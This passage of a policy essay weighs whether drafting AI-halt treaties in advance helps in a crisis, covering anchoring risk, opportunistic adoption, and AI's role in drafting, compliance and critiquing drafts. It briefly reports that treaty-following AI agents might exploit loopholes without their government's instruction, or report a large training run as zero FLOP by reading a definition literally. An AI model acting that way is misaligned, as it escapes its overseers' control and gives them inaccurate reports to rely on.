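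The sceptic's argument is weakest where it assumes that saving time is the only benefit of a draft. People who have negotiated together know each other's limits and use words in the same way, even if they throw the text away. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, informal connections between public and private organisations helped information to move. But only those who take part gain this benefit, so researchers in California who write a treaty by themselves don't build any trust between Washington and Beijing. This reply to the sceptic therefore works only for drafts that officials have argued over or practised with, and they have not yet done either with most published AI drafts.

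### Why a draft might do harm

The best counter-argument is that a prepared text can make the outcome worse. Tired negotiators given a finished document may treat its contents as settled, and each side may fear that reopening one clause will lead the other to reopen many more. Even drafters with plenty of time show signs of this. MIRI's ban uses the same 10^24 FLOP threshold as Miotti's treaty of two years earlier, although better methods had made that threshold less strict in the meantime. MIRI had its own reasons for the choice, but a diplomat in 2029 might well defend 10^24 because everybody else had used it.

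Governments may also adopt a draft that serves someone's existing goals better than it addresses the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It moved fast partly because officials had sought many of the act's surveillance powers for years. Congress set several of these powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of those permanent. People who want to halt AI for other reasons could use a financial crash in the same way, and the resulting agreement would be unstable because it would rest on a false account of what caused the crash.

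An expiry date on the draft's figures and the rule against confirming any number would reduce the first danger. Having an outside reader ask what the crisis was and which clause would have prevented it might reduce the second. Neither precaution is strong when leaders want to announce a deal within days.

Drafting may also be the wrong use of scarce time. The experts of 1986 needed only four weeks once they had good guidelines, whereas secure monitoring hardware for AI chips could take years to develop, and a crisis would not speed that up much. If there is only a one in twenty chance that governments ever use a draft, the 83 days in the calculation become about four expected days. That could still be worthwhile if a day in a crisis is worth a hundred ordinary ones. A small team can also write a treaty for far less than it costs to develop a new kind of chip, so doing one hardly prevents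 the other. But a funder who had to choose should probably pay for the hardware, and ask the engineers to describe in treaty language what inspectors could prove with it.

### Whether AI makes early texts less valuable

A language model can now produce something that looks like a complete treaty in minutes. Scher and colleagues used such models for background research and some drafting in 2025, though people wrote the vast majority of the final text. If AI halved the time needed for both drafting and checking in the invented calculation, a three-year-old draft would save about 41 days instead of 83.

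AI can't do the remaining work overnight. Somebody has to test whether inspectors can tell training from inference, compare how much power Chinese and American chips use, and find out what each government will accept. Chinese officials would also have reason to distrust a clause written by an American company's model, particularly one limiting that company's competitors. If the crisis were a loss of control over an AI system, both sides might want people to write every word.

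AI could also help states comply with a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. Rivals could then rely on each other's agents to keep a promise, with less intrusive monitoring. The article presents this as a possibility that depends on unsolved technical, legal and political problems. It mostly leaves aside the use of AI in drafting and negotiation, and it concentrates on agents that states use. MIRI's limits mostly concern companies that train models, so inspectors would still have to visit those companies.

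If such agents worked, they could make outdated wording more dangerous. The article warns that they might exploit loopholes in an agreement, whether or not their government told them to, and an old text has more loopholes. They could also make outdated wording less dangerous by applying the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation, an option the article considers, because those rules look at a treaty's purpose as well as its words. An agent that read the 32-bit definition in Miotti's treaty literally could report a huge 16-bit run as zero FLOP, while one that considered the treaty's purpose would convert the 16-bit operations to their 32-bit equivalent.

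Two governments' agents could still disagree about the purpose, just as American and Soviet lawyers did over missile defence. The article's other option is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes. Governments would need to agree on both before the agents started work. The agents would also need a stable text to follow, but the limits ought to change every few months. The agents could follow a fixed set of articles and look up the current limit in a register that both governments had signed.

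AI is useful sooner as a critic of drafts. At each revision, the owner could give the text to models from several American and Chinese companies and ask each to find a way to build what the treaty is meant to prevent without breaking its rules. A capable model would probably have noticed that the MIRI draft lets a developer split one large post-training run into a hundred small ones. Lawyers and engineers would have to check the answers, since some of the loopholes would not be real, but the test would take a few days and could be run twice a year until the draft is adopted.
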